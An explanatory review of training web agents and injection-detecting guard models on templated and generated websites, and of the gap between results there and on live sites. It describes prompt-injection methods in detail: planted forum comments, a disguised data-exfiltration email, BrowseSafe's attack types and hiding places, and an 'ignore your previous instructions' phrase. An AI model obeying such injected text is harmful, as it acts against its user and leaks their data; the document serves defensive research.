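# Training web agents against prompt injection on synthetic pages: the realism gap with live websites

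## Training on injected pages and what the realism gap is

A web agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating. Strangers write much of what it reads, and they can include instructions in the hope that the agent will follow them. Developers train agents to resist such instructions, mostly on synthetic pages rather than live websites. An agent that resists them on synthetic pages may not do so on a real shop or forum. The realism gap is the difference between synthetic pages and live websites, and between an agent's results on each. Skill at ordinary web tasks can carry over even when resistance to injected instructions does not. For example, an agent that learns to book flights on an imitation site can book them equally well on the real one, but still follow an injected instruction there that it would have resisted in training.

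### How a web agent works, and how a page can mislead it

After the user makes a request, the agent works in a loop. The browser supplies a view of the current page, the model picks an action, and the browser carries it out and returns the next page. The loop ends when the model decides it has finished and reports back. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) writes such a run as o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, where oₜ is the page view at step t and aₜ is the action. The model chooses aₜ based on the user's request and everything it has seen and done so far. A sentence it reads at step 2 can therefore still influence its action at step 20, unless the software around the model discards old pages.

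The page view is the form in which the model receives the page. It can be the HTML source, a conversion to Markdown, an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements) or a screenshot. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a test of attacks on copies of real websites, used accessibility trees with numbered elements, screenshots with the same numbers drawn on them, and bare screenshots on which the model clicks by coordinates. The choice matters for security because an instruction in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display, can reach an agent that reads the source but not one that only looks at screenshots.

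A prompt injection is text or imagery that a third party places in a page to make the agent act against its user's request. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a forum thread about camping stoves. A commenter has written that part of the thread has moved, and that to see all of it, readers must first go to their account page and change the contact address to one the commenter gives. A human reader would ignore this, but an agent may treat it as a step towards the summary and change the address. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a layered defence for browser agents and a separate benchmark of templated pages, also uses a forum comment to explain the attack.

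The agent cannot protect itself by ignoring the page, because the summary has to come from the comments and, as Hashmi and colleagues point out, a page also holds the values and controls that a task requires. Many pages also contain legitimate instructions, such as a note on a form to review an order before submitting it. The agent has to follow those and refuse the planted one, but the page's format does not reliably distinguish them.

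### What developers train

Developers train the agent itself, among other things, on injected pages, using examples or rewards. To train with examples, they collect injections, write or generate a good response to each, and fine-tune the model to produce it. A variant gives the model one response to the user's request and another to the injection, and trains it to prefer the first. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) is a language model trained this way. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the agent produces its own responses as it attempts the task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training makes the choices in well-graded attempts more likely. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train its Claude models on injections in simulated web content.

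Hashmi and colleagues object to training on fixed examples because the agent doesn't face an adaptive attacker until training has ended. They cite attackers who got past Meta-SecAlign by optimising against it. Developers can instead train the agent against an attacker that also learns. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes retraining the company's browser agent against the latest successful attacks from an automated attacker.

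Developers also train guard models, which are separate models that read a page and decide whether it contains an injection, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. The surrounding system can then block the page or warn the agent. Guards can be trained on saved, labelled pages because they only read them, whereas an agent that learns by reward needs a site that responds to its actions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that fully developed attacks usually get past such filters, because detecting an injection is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

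### Why the pages are artificial

Reinforcement learning repeats the same task many times, and each attempt should start from the same state. If the first attempt on a live shop places an order, the second starts with that order in the account, and nobody outside the shop can reset it. Live sites also block automated visitors and change over time. *WebHarbor* (2026) introduces a set of 153 rebuilt websites. In its experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on live sites, and site changes had made 22% of the tasks in the WebVoyager collection obsolete. *SynthAgent* (2025) notes that copyright and privacy make it hard to release data gathered on live sites, so others cannot repeat the work.

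A developer who owns the site can also grade a run by checking the site's database to see whether the order exists. On someone else's site, the grader is usually another language model with little more to go on than the pages the agent saw. It can make mistakes, and it reads the same untrusted text. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a coding agent rebuilds a site from screenshots and writes scripts to start and reset it. The developers then derive tasks whose outcomes a program can verify.

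Planting thousands of attacks on a public site would expose everybody else's agents to them. Without the owner's consent, it would probably also breach the site's terms, and it could break the law, depending on the country and the method. Evtimov and colleagues worked in a sandbox so that no real user would encounter their attacks. A developer could also download a live page and alter it on its own machine. This harms nobody, but the developer still has to invent the injection, even though the page is real.

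Agents can still be trained on live websites, at least for ordinary tasks. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes a system that retries failed page loads, isolates each run in its own sandbox, and can blacklist sites that are repeatedly unreachable or hostile to automation. Blacklisting leaves only sites that tolerate bots, so even this agent trains on a selected part of the web.

### The gap as a difference between two distributions

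Each test case consists of a page, a task and an injection. Let S be the distribution from which the synthetic cases come, and L the live one: the pages that agents visit in use, the tasks that users set there, and the injections that attackers plant. The attack success rate, ASR, is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The realism gap for an agent is then

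gap = ASR(L) − ASR(S)

If 2% of attacks succeed on synthetic pages and 10% on live ones, the gap is 8 percentage points. For a guard, the gap is measured in recall, the share of injected pages that it flags. Because higher recall is better, the gap is recall on synthetic pages minus recall on live ones, or recall(S) − recall(L). *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022), a general study of models that do worse in a new environment, starts from the same kind of difference. Researchers on web agents often call the gap "sim-to-real", the term *Weblica* (2026) uses for self-hosted test sites.

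ASR(S) should be measured on fresh pages made by the same process as the training pages. The agent may have memorised the answers on the training pages, in which case part of the gap between ASR(S) and ASR(L) would come from overfitting rather than a lack of realism. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts between training and use, warns that practical constraints often prevent researchers from building the exact comparison they want. ASR(L) is even harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the injections on the web to sample from, and attackers change them in response to the agents they encounter.

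Synthetic and live pages differ in three ways. First, the page around the injection differs. Real pages carry cookie dialogs and other clutter that "sterile" environments omit, according to *WebForge* (2026), a system for generating test websites. Second, the injection itself differs in wording, position and aim. OpenAI gives the example of an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a colleague following up on restructuring documents. It mixes ordinary errands with a request to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. The email worked half the time in testing, and it looks nothing like "ignore your previous instructions". Third, the page behaves differently over time. Within a single run, live pages can have late-loading content, redirects, network errors and states that vary unpredictably, according to *OpenWebRL*. Over months, real sites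 change at a pace experimenters don't control, and *TimeWarp* (2026) criticizes simulated sites for not capturing the web's dynamic complexity.

These differences correspond to separate factors in the probability of a run: the chance of drawing a given page and task, the chance of a given injection on that page, and the chance that an action leads to a given next page. The agent's own choices are a further factor, but that one stays the same as long as the model does. An experimenter can therefore exchange one factor at a time. Write A(page, injection, behaviour) for the attack success rate, with s for synthetic and l for live in each place. Then

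gap = [A(l,s,s) − A(s,s,s)] + [A(l,l,s) − A(l,s,s)] + [A(l,l,l) − A(l,l,s)]

and the brackets give the share of the page, of the injection and of the behaviour over time.

The share of the gap attributed to the pages or to the injections depends on which is changed first. Suppose that, with behaviour held fixed, 2% of attacks succeed when everything is synthetic, 4% with live pages only, 5% with live injections only, and 10% with both. The injections then account for 6 points if the pages are changed first, but 3 if the injections are. Zhang, Singh and colleagues solve this by averaging over all orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. Here that is 4.5 points for the injections and 3.5 for the pages. They also estimate the mixed settings without running them, by giving more weight to source samples that resemble the target. This requires every target case to be possible in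 the source, which suits the web poorly because live pages contain things that no template produces. A developer therefore has to build and test the mixed settings, for example by pasting the training injections into saved copies of live pages.

Making synthetic pages more realistic can also achieve only so much in theory. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents standard results that bound the error on the target (here, live websites) by the sum of three terms. These are the error on the source (synthetic pages), a distance between the two distributions, and a term that nobody can estimate and that is large when no single rule does well on both. Making synthetic pages resemble live ones reduces only the distance. If "confirm your address in the account settings first" is an attack in the training set and a genuine requirement on some real shop, imitating the shop's layout more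 closely will not help. However, this is an upper bound, so a large distance does not prove that an agent will lose its resistance to injection on live websites.

### A perfect score from the wrong cue

A guard can do well on synthetic pages without learning anything useful. In an invented example, a developer fills a forum template 1,000 times and plants an injection in half of the pages. The script adds each injection as a comment but omits the date that every other comment carries, so the guard can find every injection by looking for undated text. On the live forums in this example, attackers post through the ordinary comment form, which dates every comment, while 12 pages in 100 happen to contain something undated, such as a pinned notice.

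| Test pages | Injected pages flagged | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh pages from the same script | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Live pages | 12 of 100 | 12 of 100 |

On live pages, a missing date is unrelated to whether the page contains an injection, so the guard flags injected and clean pages equally often and does no better than chance. Testing on more pages from the same script would not have revealed the problem.

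*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule, which works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere, a shortcut. The paper's best-known example is a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did badly on scans from new hospitals.

Injection detectors can also learn to recognise the dataset a sample came from instead of the attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. When the test samples came from the same datasets as the training samples, AUC (the chance that a random malicious sample scores higher than a random harmless one) was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely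 harmless, so recognising one of them was enough to classify its samples. These were text prompts rather than web pages, but the recorded agent runs in *AgentDrift* (2026) have a similar leak. A lookup that checks only which simulated world a run took place in separates attacked from harmless runs with 86.1% accuracy, against 55.8% for always guessing the more common class. Its accuracy is 93.3% for web runs but 47.7% for email runs, which suggests that the leak is avoidable.

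### What to measure

A guard that flags every page has perfect recall, so recall should be reported with the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless pages that the guard flags. Even a low false-positive rate matters because nearly all pages are harmless. If one page in 10,000 contains an injection, a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones in a million pages.

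The realism gap also affects false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 (F1 combines recall and precision, with a maximum of 1) still flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts taken from public collections. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so the figure does not estimate the false alarm rate in everyday use. When they added difficult harmless examples to the training data, false alarms nearly vanished on similar prompts but largely persisted on those from public collections.

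An agent's attack success rate can be measured loosely or strictly. Evtimov and colleagues count how often the agent leaves the user's task for the attacker's, and separately how often it completes the attacker's task. For OpenAI's o1 model the figures were 86% and 17%, which they call "security by incompetence". This can distort the realism gap, because an agent that is less capable on live sites than on its training sites will fail more often at the attacker's task as well as the user's, and so may look safer on the live web by the strict measure. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

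Any attack success rate should therefore be reported with task completion, the share of tasks that the agent finishes as the user asked, measured with and without attacks. An agent that stops immediately never carries out an attack, but it also never finishes a task. Hashmi and colleagues call the proper aim "task-preserving robustness", meaning that the agent completes the user's goal despite the competing instruction, as long as the task remains feasible. Task completion can't replace attack success as a measure either, because an agent can fail a task by getting lost rather than by following the attacker, and it can finish the user's task while also carrying out the attacker's.

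Both numbers can look good simply because the agent never read the injection. In one *WASP* task, the agent has to comment on a software issue to say that somebody is working on it, which it can do without opening the description that contains the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces this with a task that depends on the description, in which the agent must post one reply if the issue mentions critical data loss and a different one if it does not. The same error is easy to make on live pages, since a planted comment may be far below the point where the agent stopped scrolling.

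## Pages assembled from templates

A developer writes the layout of a templated page once, and a script fills it many times. The layout for a forum thread, for instance, fixes the header, the comment column and the reply box, and leaves slots for the title, usernames and comment text. On each run the script draws new content for the slots, and it may also vary the colours or the number of comments. On some pages it also writes an injection into a place the developer has set aside, such as a comment or a hidden form field, and records what it put where. MiniWoB, a set of small browser tasks that researchers at Stanford and OpenAI published in 2017, is an early example without injections. Each page held a few buttons or fields, and a script changed their labels and values at each attempt.

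The number of pages grows much faster than the variety in them. With 20 titles, 50 opening posts and 30 injections, one layout yields 30,000 different pages, all with the same markup around the slots. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) built text prompts this way from 12 task templates and 48 short documents. These allow at most 576 pairings for the dataset's 3,433 such prompts, so each pairing appears about six times on average with a different instruction inserted.

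### The BrowseSafe pipeline

BrowseSafe (Zhang and colleagues at Purdue University and Perplexity, November 2025) applies the method to whole web pages. It uses them to train and test a guard model, not an agent. The dataset has 14,719 pages, with 11,039 for training and 3,680 for testing.

The researchers took 100,000 tool outputs from a production browser agent with millions of active users, restricted to commonly visited domains and with personal details removed. They used these outputs to derive the pages' HTML scaffolds and to decide how the pages should vary. The text that fills the scaffolds also comes from real websites and is anonymised. A template system wraps this text in one of eight HTML styles, which range from clean semantic markup to pages crowded with attributes and pages that resemble the output of web frameworks. The content covers workplace tools, education, social media,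 entertainment and shopping.

The pipeline then adds distractors, which are harmless elements that resemble the hiding places of attacks, to both harmless and injected pages. Ordinary websites contain HTML comments, data attributes (values that a page's code attaches to an element), text hidden for accessibility and form fields that carry security tokens. If only the injected pages had such elements, a guard could detect attacks by looking for them. A script inserts some distractors, and a language model produces others by rewriting existing content.

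The pipeline inserts the attack last. There are eleven types of attack, including plain orders to ignore previous instructions, fake messages from the user, urgent requests in the name of a chief executive, hypothetical questions ("How would you send user data to...") and instructions in a language other than English. The pipeline can hide the attack in markup that the browser does not display or work it into the visible text. For visible text, it takes the site's domain and brand names from the page and invents a lookalike address such as website-audit-services.com. It then picks a paragraph, list item, footer or table cell and has a language model rewrite that element so that the malicious request fits the subject. The wording can be explicit, indirect ("Standard procedure requires...") or "stealth", which avoids every typical trigger word.

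The placements are less varied than this list suggests. Of the 1,835 injected test pages, 781 have the attack in hidden markup and 1,028 in a rewritten paragraph. Footers, list items and table cells account for the other 26, with only two in table cells. Rewritten paragraphs are so common because the pipeline falls back on them whenever its first choice does not suit the page, which happened 876 times.

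### Results on BrowseSafe's own test pages

The guard is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight language model. According to Zhang and colleagues, it takes a page's raw HTML and answers "yes" or "no". They compared it with PromptGuard-2, a family of small open classifiers from Meta; OpenAI's open safety model gpt-oss-safeguard; and the frontier models of late 2025. The table shows each model at its best setting. Precision is the share of flagged pages that contain an injection. The last column follows from precision and recall, given that half of the test pages contain an injection.

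| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2 (86M) | 0.360 | 0.221 | 0.983 | under 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 0.796 | 0.664 | 0.994 | under 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.810 | 0.866 | 0.760 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.930 | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.863 | 0.801 | 0.935 | 6% |
| BrowseSafe | 0.904 | 0.841 | 0.978 | 2% |

PromptGuard-2 missed nearly four in five injections. Haiku 4.5 found more of them than BrowseSafe did, but it also flagged over a quarter of the harmless pages. Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer on 669 pages, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag. It took 23 to 36 seconds to process a typical page, compared with less than one second for BrowseSafe.

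The comparison favours BrowseSafe, because it is the only model in the table that had trained on 11,039 pages from the same pipeline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that most of the other models would equal or beat it after the same fine-tuning. Its four-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 therefore measures how much training on pages from these templates helps on other pages from the same templates. BrowseSafe's score of 0.841 is recall(S), its recall on synthetic pages. The experiment did not measure recall(L), the recall on live websites, so the realism gap cannot be calculated from it.

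Results also vary widely by placement, which the average doesn't show. The researchers report balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of harmless pages that a guard lets through. BrowseSafe scores 0.99 when the attack is in an HTML comment, a data attribute or a hidden form field, and 0.86 when it is in a rewritten paragraph. Since it lets through about 98% of harmless pages, these scores imply that it catches nearly all the hidden attacks but only about three quarters of those in paragraphs. The lower score is probably the better guide to a forum or review page, where a stranger can usually add visible text but not markup.

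The other models have the same weakness. Averaged over all of them, balanced accuracy was 91.6% for data attributes and about 75% for paragraphs. It was 84.6% for explicit wording, 78.1% for indirect and 75.3% for stealth. Instructions in other languages were the hardest attack type to detect (76.0%), and attempts to extract the agent's system prompt were the easiest (85.0%).

Longer pages may also cause more false alarms. The released guard splits any page over 16,384 tokens into pieces and flags the whole page if it flags any piece. If each harmless piece had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a page of ten pieces would have an 18% chance.

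### The distractor experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested whether distractors confuse detectors. The average balanced accuracy of all the models was 90.5% on test pages with no distractors and 81.3% on pages with three. The researchers conclude that many models mistake the structure of a complex page for malicious intent.

That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 44 pages had no distractors, while 340 had three, and no page had one or two. If half of the 44 were injected, four wrong answers on those injected pages would lower a model's score by nine points. The group sizes add up to the whole test set, so each page seems to have been in only one group, and the 44 may have been easier for some other reason, such as length. If every extra distractor were another chance to go wrong, accuracy should fall steadily as distractors are added, but from three to twelve the average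 stayed between 79.6% and 83.1% with no trend. Balanced accuracy also combines the two kinds of error, so it is unclear whether the distractors caused false alarms or drew attention away from real attacks.

The researchers report that guards trained without distractors memorised the vocabulary of the attacks and did poorly on realistic ones, but they give no numbers. The obvious way to test whether distractors make a better guard would be to train two guards on the same pages, one with distractors and one without, and run both on pages from another source.

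### Holding out sites, attack types and placements

Another experiment comes closer to testing transfer. The researchers retrained the guard several times, each time excluding one kind of material from the training set and then testing the guard on it.

| What the guard had not seen in training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (ordinary split) | 0.905 |
| The source websites | 0.935 |
| The attack types | 0.863 |
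| The placements | 0.788 |

The first held-out test changes only the website that the text came from. The page around the text still has one of the same eight styles, with distractors from the same generator and an attack from the same pipeline. Zhang and colleagues read the result as robust generalisation to new websites, but a guard that had learned to recognise the pipeline's patterns would pass just as easily. Leaving one or more of the eight styles out of training would expose such a guard, and the researchers report no such test.

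The score for new websites is also higher than the baseline. The researchers suggest that their standard test set happens to contain harder sites, since unfamiliar text is unlikely to help. If so, each row of the table reflects the difficulty of its test pages as well as their novelty. This affects the last row most. Attacks in visible paragraphs are harder to detect than hidden ones, even for a guard trained on both, so part of the fall to 0.788 could come from which placements were left out. The researchers do not list those placements.

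Even so, a fall of nearly 12 points is large. If precision stayed at 0.978, an F1 of 0.788 would mean a recall of about 0.66, so the guard would miss about one injection in three. Live websites can contain text in many places that the pipeline never uses, such as image captions, calendar invitations or file names. The researchers acknowledge that the guard struggled with some other unfamiliar variations that frontier models handled better, and they propose passing borderline pages to a slower reasoning model.

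### How a guard can learn the template

A guard can learn a shortcut from any feature that the script puts on injected pages more often than on harmless ones. Suppose that 90% of injected pages contain a hidden form field and 30% of harmless ones do. The presence of a field then triples the odds of an injection, whatever the field contains. Distractors bring the two percentages together, until their ratio is close to 1 and the presence of a field alone no longer helps the guard detect an injection.

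This removes only the cues that the developer has thought of. In the earlier example of the undated comments, adding hidden fields to all pages would not have helped. A distractor can also be the same kind of element as the attack but differ in its details. Two of the sample attacks printed by Zhang and colleagues are in an attribute called "data-instruction", while one of the harmless pages in Perplexity's *BrowseSafe-Bench*, the published dataset, has attributes with names like "data-variant" and values of a word or two. If that difference ran through the whole dataset, a guard could detect attacks by the attribute's name or the length of its value, without considering what the text means.

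Nearly all the attacks try to get the agent to send data somewhere, as the researchers note, and the rewritten ones often include an address that resembles the site's own. Looking for suspicious addresses is sensible, so this cue is not purely an artefact of the template. But a guard that relies on it would miss a planted comment that asks the agent to give a product five stars, and might flag a real shop that uses an outside firm for its support desk.

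Developers can balance a template more carefully than BrowseSafe does. Its successor, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds a control by pairing every injected page with a copy that lacks only the injection. Akhi instead put both malicious and harmless instructions inside the quoted document and after it, so a rule based on position alone is right only 54.4% of the time. Akhi's harmless prompts also use words like "ignore" and "override" innocently, as in a question about ignoring whitespace in code.

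A detector trained on these prompts scored 100% on a random tenth of them, but 75.5% on a test set made up mostly of attack types it had not seen. Repetition may explain some of the perfect score, since 70.1% of the prompts in the random test began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. On the harder test, the detector caught every attack of two types it had seen in training, but only 18.2% of those written in reversed text or an encoding such as base64. An existing detector from the company ProtectAI caught all 300 of these attacks without training on the dataset.

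When Akhi added just 24 examples of the missing types to the training set, accuracy on the relevant part of the test rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Careful balancing had therefore removed the easy cues without teaching the detector to recognise malicious intent in general, and its accuracy depended on whether it had seen the type before. A developer with a template can add a known attack in minutes, but this does not help against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

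Fomin offers a way to look for such shortcuts inside a classifier. He trained it on all of his datasets, then again with each dataset left out, and compared the weight that it gave to each feature:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i. An r near 1 means the feature is useful whichever dataset is missing. If a weight of 2.0 drops to 0.1 when one collection of emails is removed, r is 0.05, and the feature mostly served to recognise those emails. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts by this measure, depending on the model. Mixing harmless and malicious samples in the same dataset did not solve the problem. Across five such datasets, ordinary cross-validation still overstated performance by 12.5 points. Standard remedies such as adversarial training and reweighting the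 samples did not solve it either.

The datasets contained prompts rather than web pages, but the same procedure would work with template styles in place of datasets. Eight styles would require eight extra training runs, which is feasible for a guard of this size.

### What templates offer and what they leave out

The main attraction of templates is control. Because the script decides where every attack goes, a developer can produce a thousand pages that differ only in placement, or generate more attacks placed in paragraphs if a guard is weak on those. The pipeline also writes the labels itself, and a "yes" always means that the script inserted an injection. It does not mean that an agent would have obeyed it, and Zhang and colleagues measured only detection, not attack success. The pages are also easy to store and share, and unlike a live site, they stay the same from one experiment to the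 next.

The repetition is visible even in a small sample. Nine of the first ten training pages that Perplexity displays open with a block whose name ends in "container" or "wrapper", such as "discord-app-container" and "instagram-container". The pages set their colours and fonts directly in the HTML tags. Real sites usually keep most of this styling in separate stylesheets and build much of the page with scripts after it loads. A guard that reads raw HTML would therefore receive very different code from the real Discord or Instagram, even where the real and synthetic pages look alike on screen.

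Each page in the dataset is also a single string of HTML that the guard reads as text. No scripts run, nothing loads late, and the buttons don't lead anywhere. Such a page is enough for a guard, and could also be used to train an agent's response to one page at a time, but it cannot show what the agent does next. In the camping-stove example, the harm occurs on the account page. A templated forum page contains the planted comment but has no account page behind it, so the agent has nothing to change and a grader has no result to check.

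Templates can respond to actions if the developer programs them to, as MiniWoB's did. Each control needs its own code, and a shop with a search box, a basket and a checkout needs many controls that use the same basket data. Writing that code by hand for hundreds of sites would remove most of the cost advantage of templates.

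## Websites written by language models

Templates take a lot of work once every button needs its own code, but a coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and corrects programs) can write that code. It turns a short description into a whole site with working menus, forms and a basket, and also writes tasks to carry out there. In *Weblica*, researchers at Apple made 2,560 training sites this way, with 44,227 tasks. These sites are invented, whereas in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* a coding agent copies existing ones.

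### From a description to a working site

To decide which skills the sites should exercise, the Apple researchers ran an open-weight model on the tasks in Online-Mind2Web and had GPT-5.2 name the skills that each run required, such as opening a dropdown menu. They merged the resulting 19,721 skills into 144 groups. For each site, they gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a skill to target, one of 1,160 kinds of website (such as a bank or a yoga studio) and one of 961 visual styles. Claude Code wrote the site in plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and an image model supplied the banners and product photos. Claude Code then took screenshots of the site in a browser and kept correcting it until the pages displayed properly and the tasks worked. Each site has at least ten tasks. On a motocross site, for example, one task is to change the rider's number from 42 to 77 on the profile page, rename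 the team and save.

The sites have no server-side database. A script keeps data such as the contents of a basket in the browser's storage. Because everything runs locally, resets and ordinary actions each take 50 to 150 milliseconds. Ordinary actions previously took about 1.5 seconds. Overall, training became 30–40% faster.

GPT-4o decides whether a run succeeded by reading the task, the agent's actions, the screenshots and a list of criteria. One task, adding a medicine to a health app, has nine criteria, from opening the right menu to seeing a confirmation. GPT-4o agreed with human graders 88% of the time.

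*InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates websites along with a program to check each task. It starts from a phrase such as "online bookstore website" and has a language model write suitable tasks. It then uses the tasks to work out what data the site must hold, which pages it needs and which functions those pages will share. Without this shared plan, a model that writes pages separately often gives them incompatible data formats. The system fills the catalogue so that every task is possible, for example by including products under $50 if a task asks for one. It writes code and tests together, and sends each failed test back to the model until all pass or it reaches a limit.

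The system also adds checkpoints to the site's code. For a purchase, these record whether the agent has searched, viewed a product, put it in the basket and checked out. A short program turns them into a score, so an agent that gets halfway earns partial credit. Partial credit helps because the training method compares several attempts at the same task, and the agent learns nothing when all the attempts score the same. Over four attempts at each of 4,000 tasks, the scores differed on 767 tasks with partial credit, but on only 174 with pass-or-fail scoring. Generating a site costs about $1.93 and takes about 20 minutes.

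### Weblica's cached pages

The other half of *Weblica* consists of recordings of real websites. While an agent browses a site, the software saves every request the browser sends and every response it receives. During training, the browser receives the saved responses and never contacts the site. The same click rarely produces exactly the same request twice, because requests contain timestamps and session tokens. The researchers therefore replay each session, find the requests that no longer match, and generate rules for that site that ignore the changing parts. They then cut off the network and keep only the sessions in which the agent still completes its task. This left about 15,600 environments.

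The cached pages have the real sites' appearance and code, but the browser can respond faithfully only to requests that resemble recorded ones. An injection that sends the agent to its account page would therefore fail unless the original session opened that page. The selection also favours sites that record cleanly and tasks that an existing agent could already solve.

The researchers trained an agent on each half separately, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model that works from screenshots. All three tests use live websites. Online-Mind2Web covers many kinds of task, WebTailBench covers less common ones, and DeepShop covers shopping.

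| Training | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.6% | 21.8% | 24.1% |
| Cached real pages | 35.3% | 30.2% | 35.8% |
| Generated sites | 39.2% | 33.5% | 34.2% |

The agent trained on generated sites did better on two of the tests. The difference on DeepShop is too small to be meaningful, since that agent's score varied by about 1.7 points between runs. Mixing the halves did not improve the results further.

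Real pages are therefore not automatically better for teaching task skills. A plausible reason is that a generated site responds to whatever the agent tries, whereas a recording responds only near the path somebody already took. However, the comparison is not entirely even, because the researchers derived the list of skills for the generated sites from runs on Online-Mind2Web, where those sites have their largest lead. The result is also weak evidence about injections, because an agent could learn to use dropdown menus from an unrealistic page and still need realistic ones to learn which text to distrust.

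### Convergence on one style

The researchers supplied categories and styles because, without them, the generated sites converged on a narrow range of looks and content. Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, trace this convergence to the choices a prompt leaves open. A request for a bakery's website does not specify where the menu goes or how many columns there are, and a model tends to make these choices the same way each time. Requesting a law firm's website instead changes the text and pictures but still leaves most of these choices open.

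*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) links homogeneous web design to generative AI's tendency to reproduce the dominant styles in its training data. *Design Theater* (2026) also reports reduced variation in the output of design tools, even when the tools label their choices as tailored to the user.

Triaridis and colleagues also measured the convergence. They had GPT-5.5 write ten pages from each of 100 prompts and computed the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of effectively different items in a set. Ten identical pages would score 1, and ten with nothing in common would score 10. The scores were 2.4 for the pages' appearance and 2.2 for their HTML structure. Scores near 10 were unlikely because the ten pages had the same content, but the model produced more varied pages when given explicit design features, which the researchers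 had found by having another model compare existing pages. Features from 10,000 simple synthetic pages raised the scores to 4.1 and 4.0, and features from 484 more realistic pages raised them to 3.5 and 3.3.

The more realistic collection thus produced less variety. It was also much smaller, and a different model analysed it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of realism. Even so, it shows that a developer can make training sites more varied without making them more like the live web.

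When generated websites look alike, an agent can learn shortcuts more easily. If every generated forum shows comments in white boxes with round profile pictures, and the developer plants all the injections there, the agent could learn to distrust white boxes instead of strangers' text. That would not help it on an old forum laid out as a plain table. Sampling from hundreds of styles makes this shortcut less reliable.

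Using a language model to write the sites may not vary their underlying code, however. The pages in *InfiniteWeb* connect their buttons to scripts through attributes with names such as "data-action", and Claude Code wrote every generated site in *Weblica* without outside frameworks. An agent that works from screenshots doesn't see the code, but a guard that reads HTML would see the same coding habits on every training page, much as it would with a template.

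### Sites that look right but do not work

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, examined 500 generated sites, including shops, banks and social networks, before any corrections. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. On the other tasks, an agent could take the correct steps and still receive a failing grade, which teaches it to avoid those steps.

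| Type of defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Structural | The checkout link leads to a missing page |
| Semantic | The price field reads "TBD" |
| Consistency | A product costs $49 in the list and $59 on its own page |
| Feasibility | The "Add to cart" button does not respond |

Semantic defects were the most common but often did little damage. Feasibility defects were rarer and hurt training most.

One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The pages looked plausible, but the mouse cost $24.99 in the list and $34.99 on its own page. "Add to cart" changed the display but added nothing to the stored basket, and the site had no working way to reach the basket. The task counted as complete when the order's status became "placed", but no button on the site could set that status.

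The repair method first converts each site into an explicit structure that programs can check:

- **Navigation.** A program follows the links from the home page and reports pages that it cannot reach and links that have no target. The repair adds the missing pages or links.
- **Database bindings.** Every value on a page must come from an existing database field. If two pages disagree, the repair copies the database's value to both, so the mouse costs $24.99 everywhere.
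- **State changes.** Each control that alters stored data carries a marker, which specifies the conditions for its use and the fields that it may read or write. When the agent uses such a control during training, a language model proposes the change and a program rejects it if it breaks these rules. Scrolling and following links run as ordinary code, whereas a world model would predict every page.
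- **Task constraints.** For each task, the method searches for a sequence of actions, up to a maximum length, that ends in the required state. If it finds none, it adds whatever is missing, such as a button that places the order.

Four GPT-4 verifiers look for problems that fixed rules miss, such as implausible content. The method repairs defects in order of priority, taking into account their severity, how many other defects depend on them and how much of the site they affect. After each repair, it rechecks only the affected part of the site.

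The database can then supply the reward for each step:

reward = [task complete] + 0.5 × (increase in progress) − 0.2 × [rejected change] − 0.01

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Progress is the weighted share of the task's conditions that the agent has met. If the mouse task has five equally weighted conditions, putting the right mouse in the basket raises progress by 0.2 and earns 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09.

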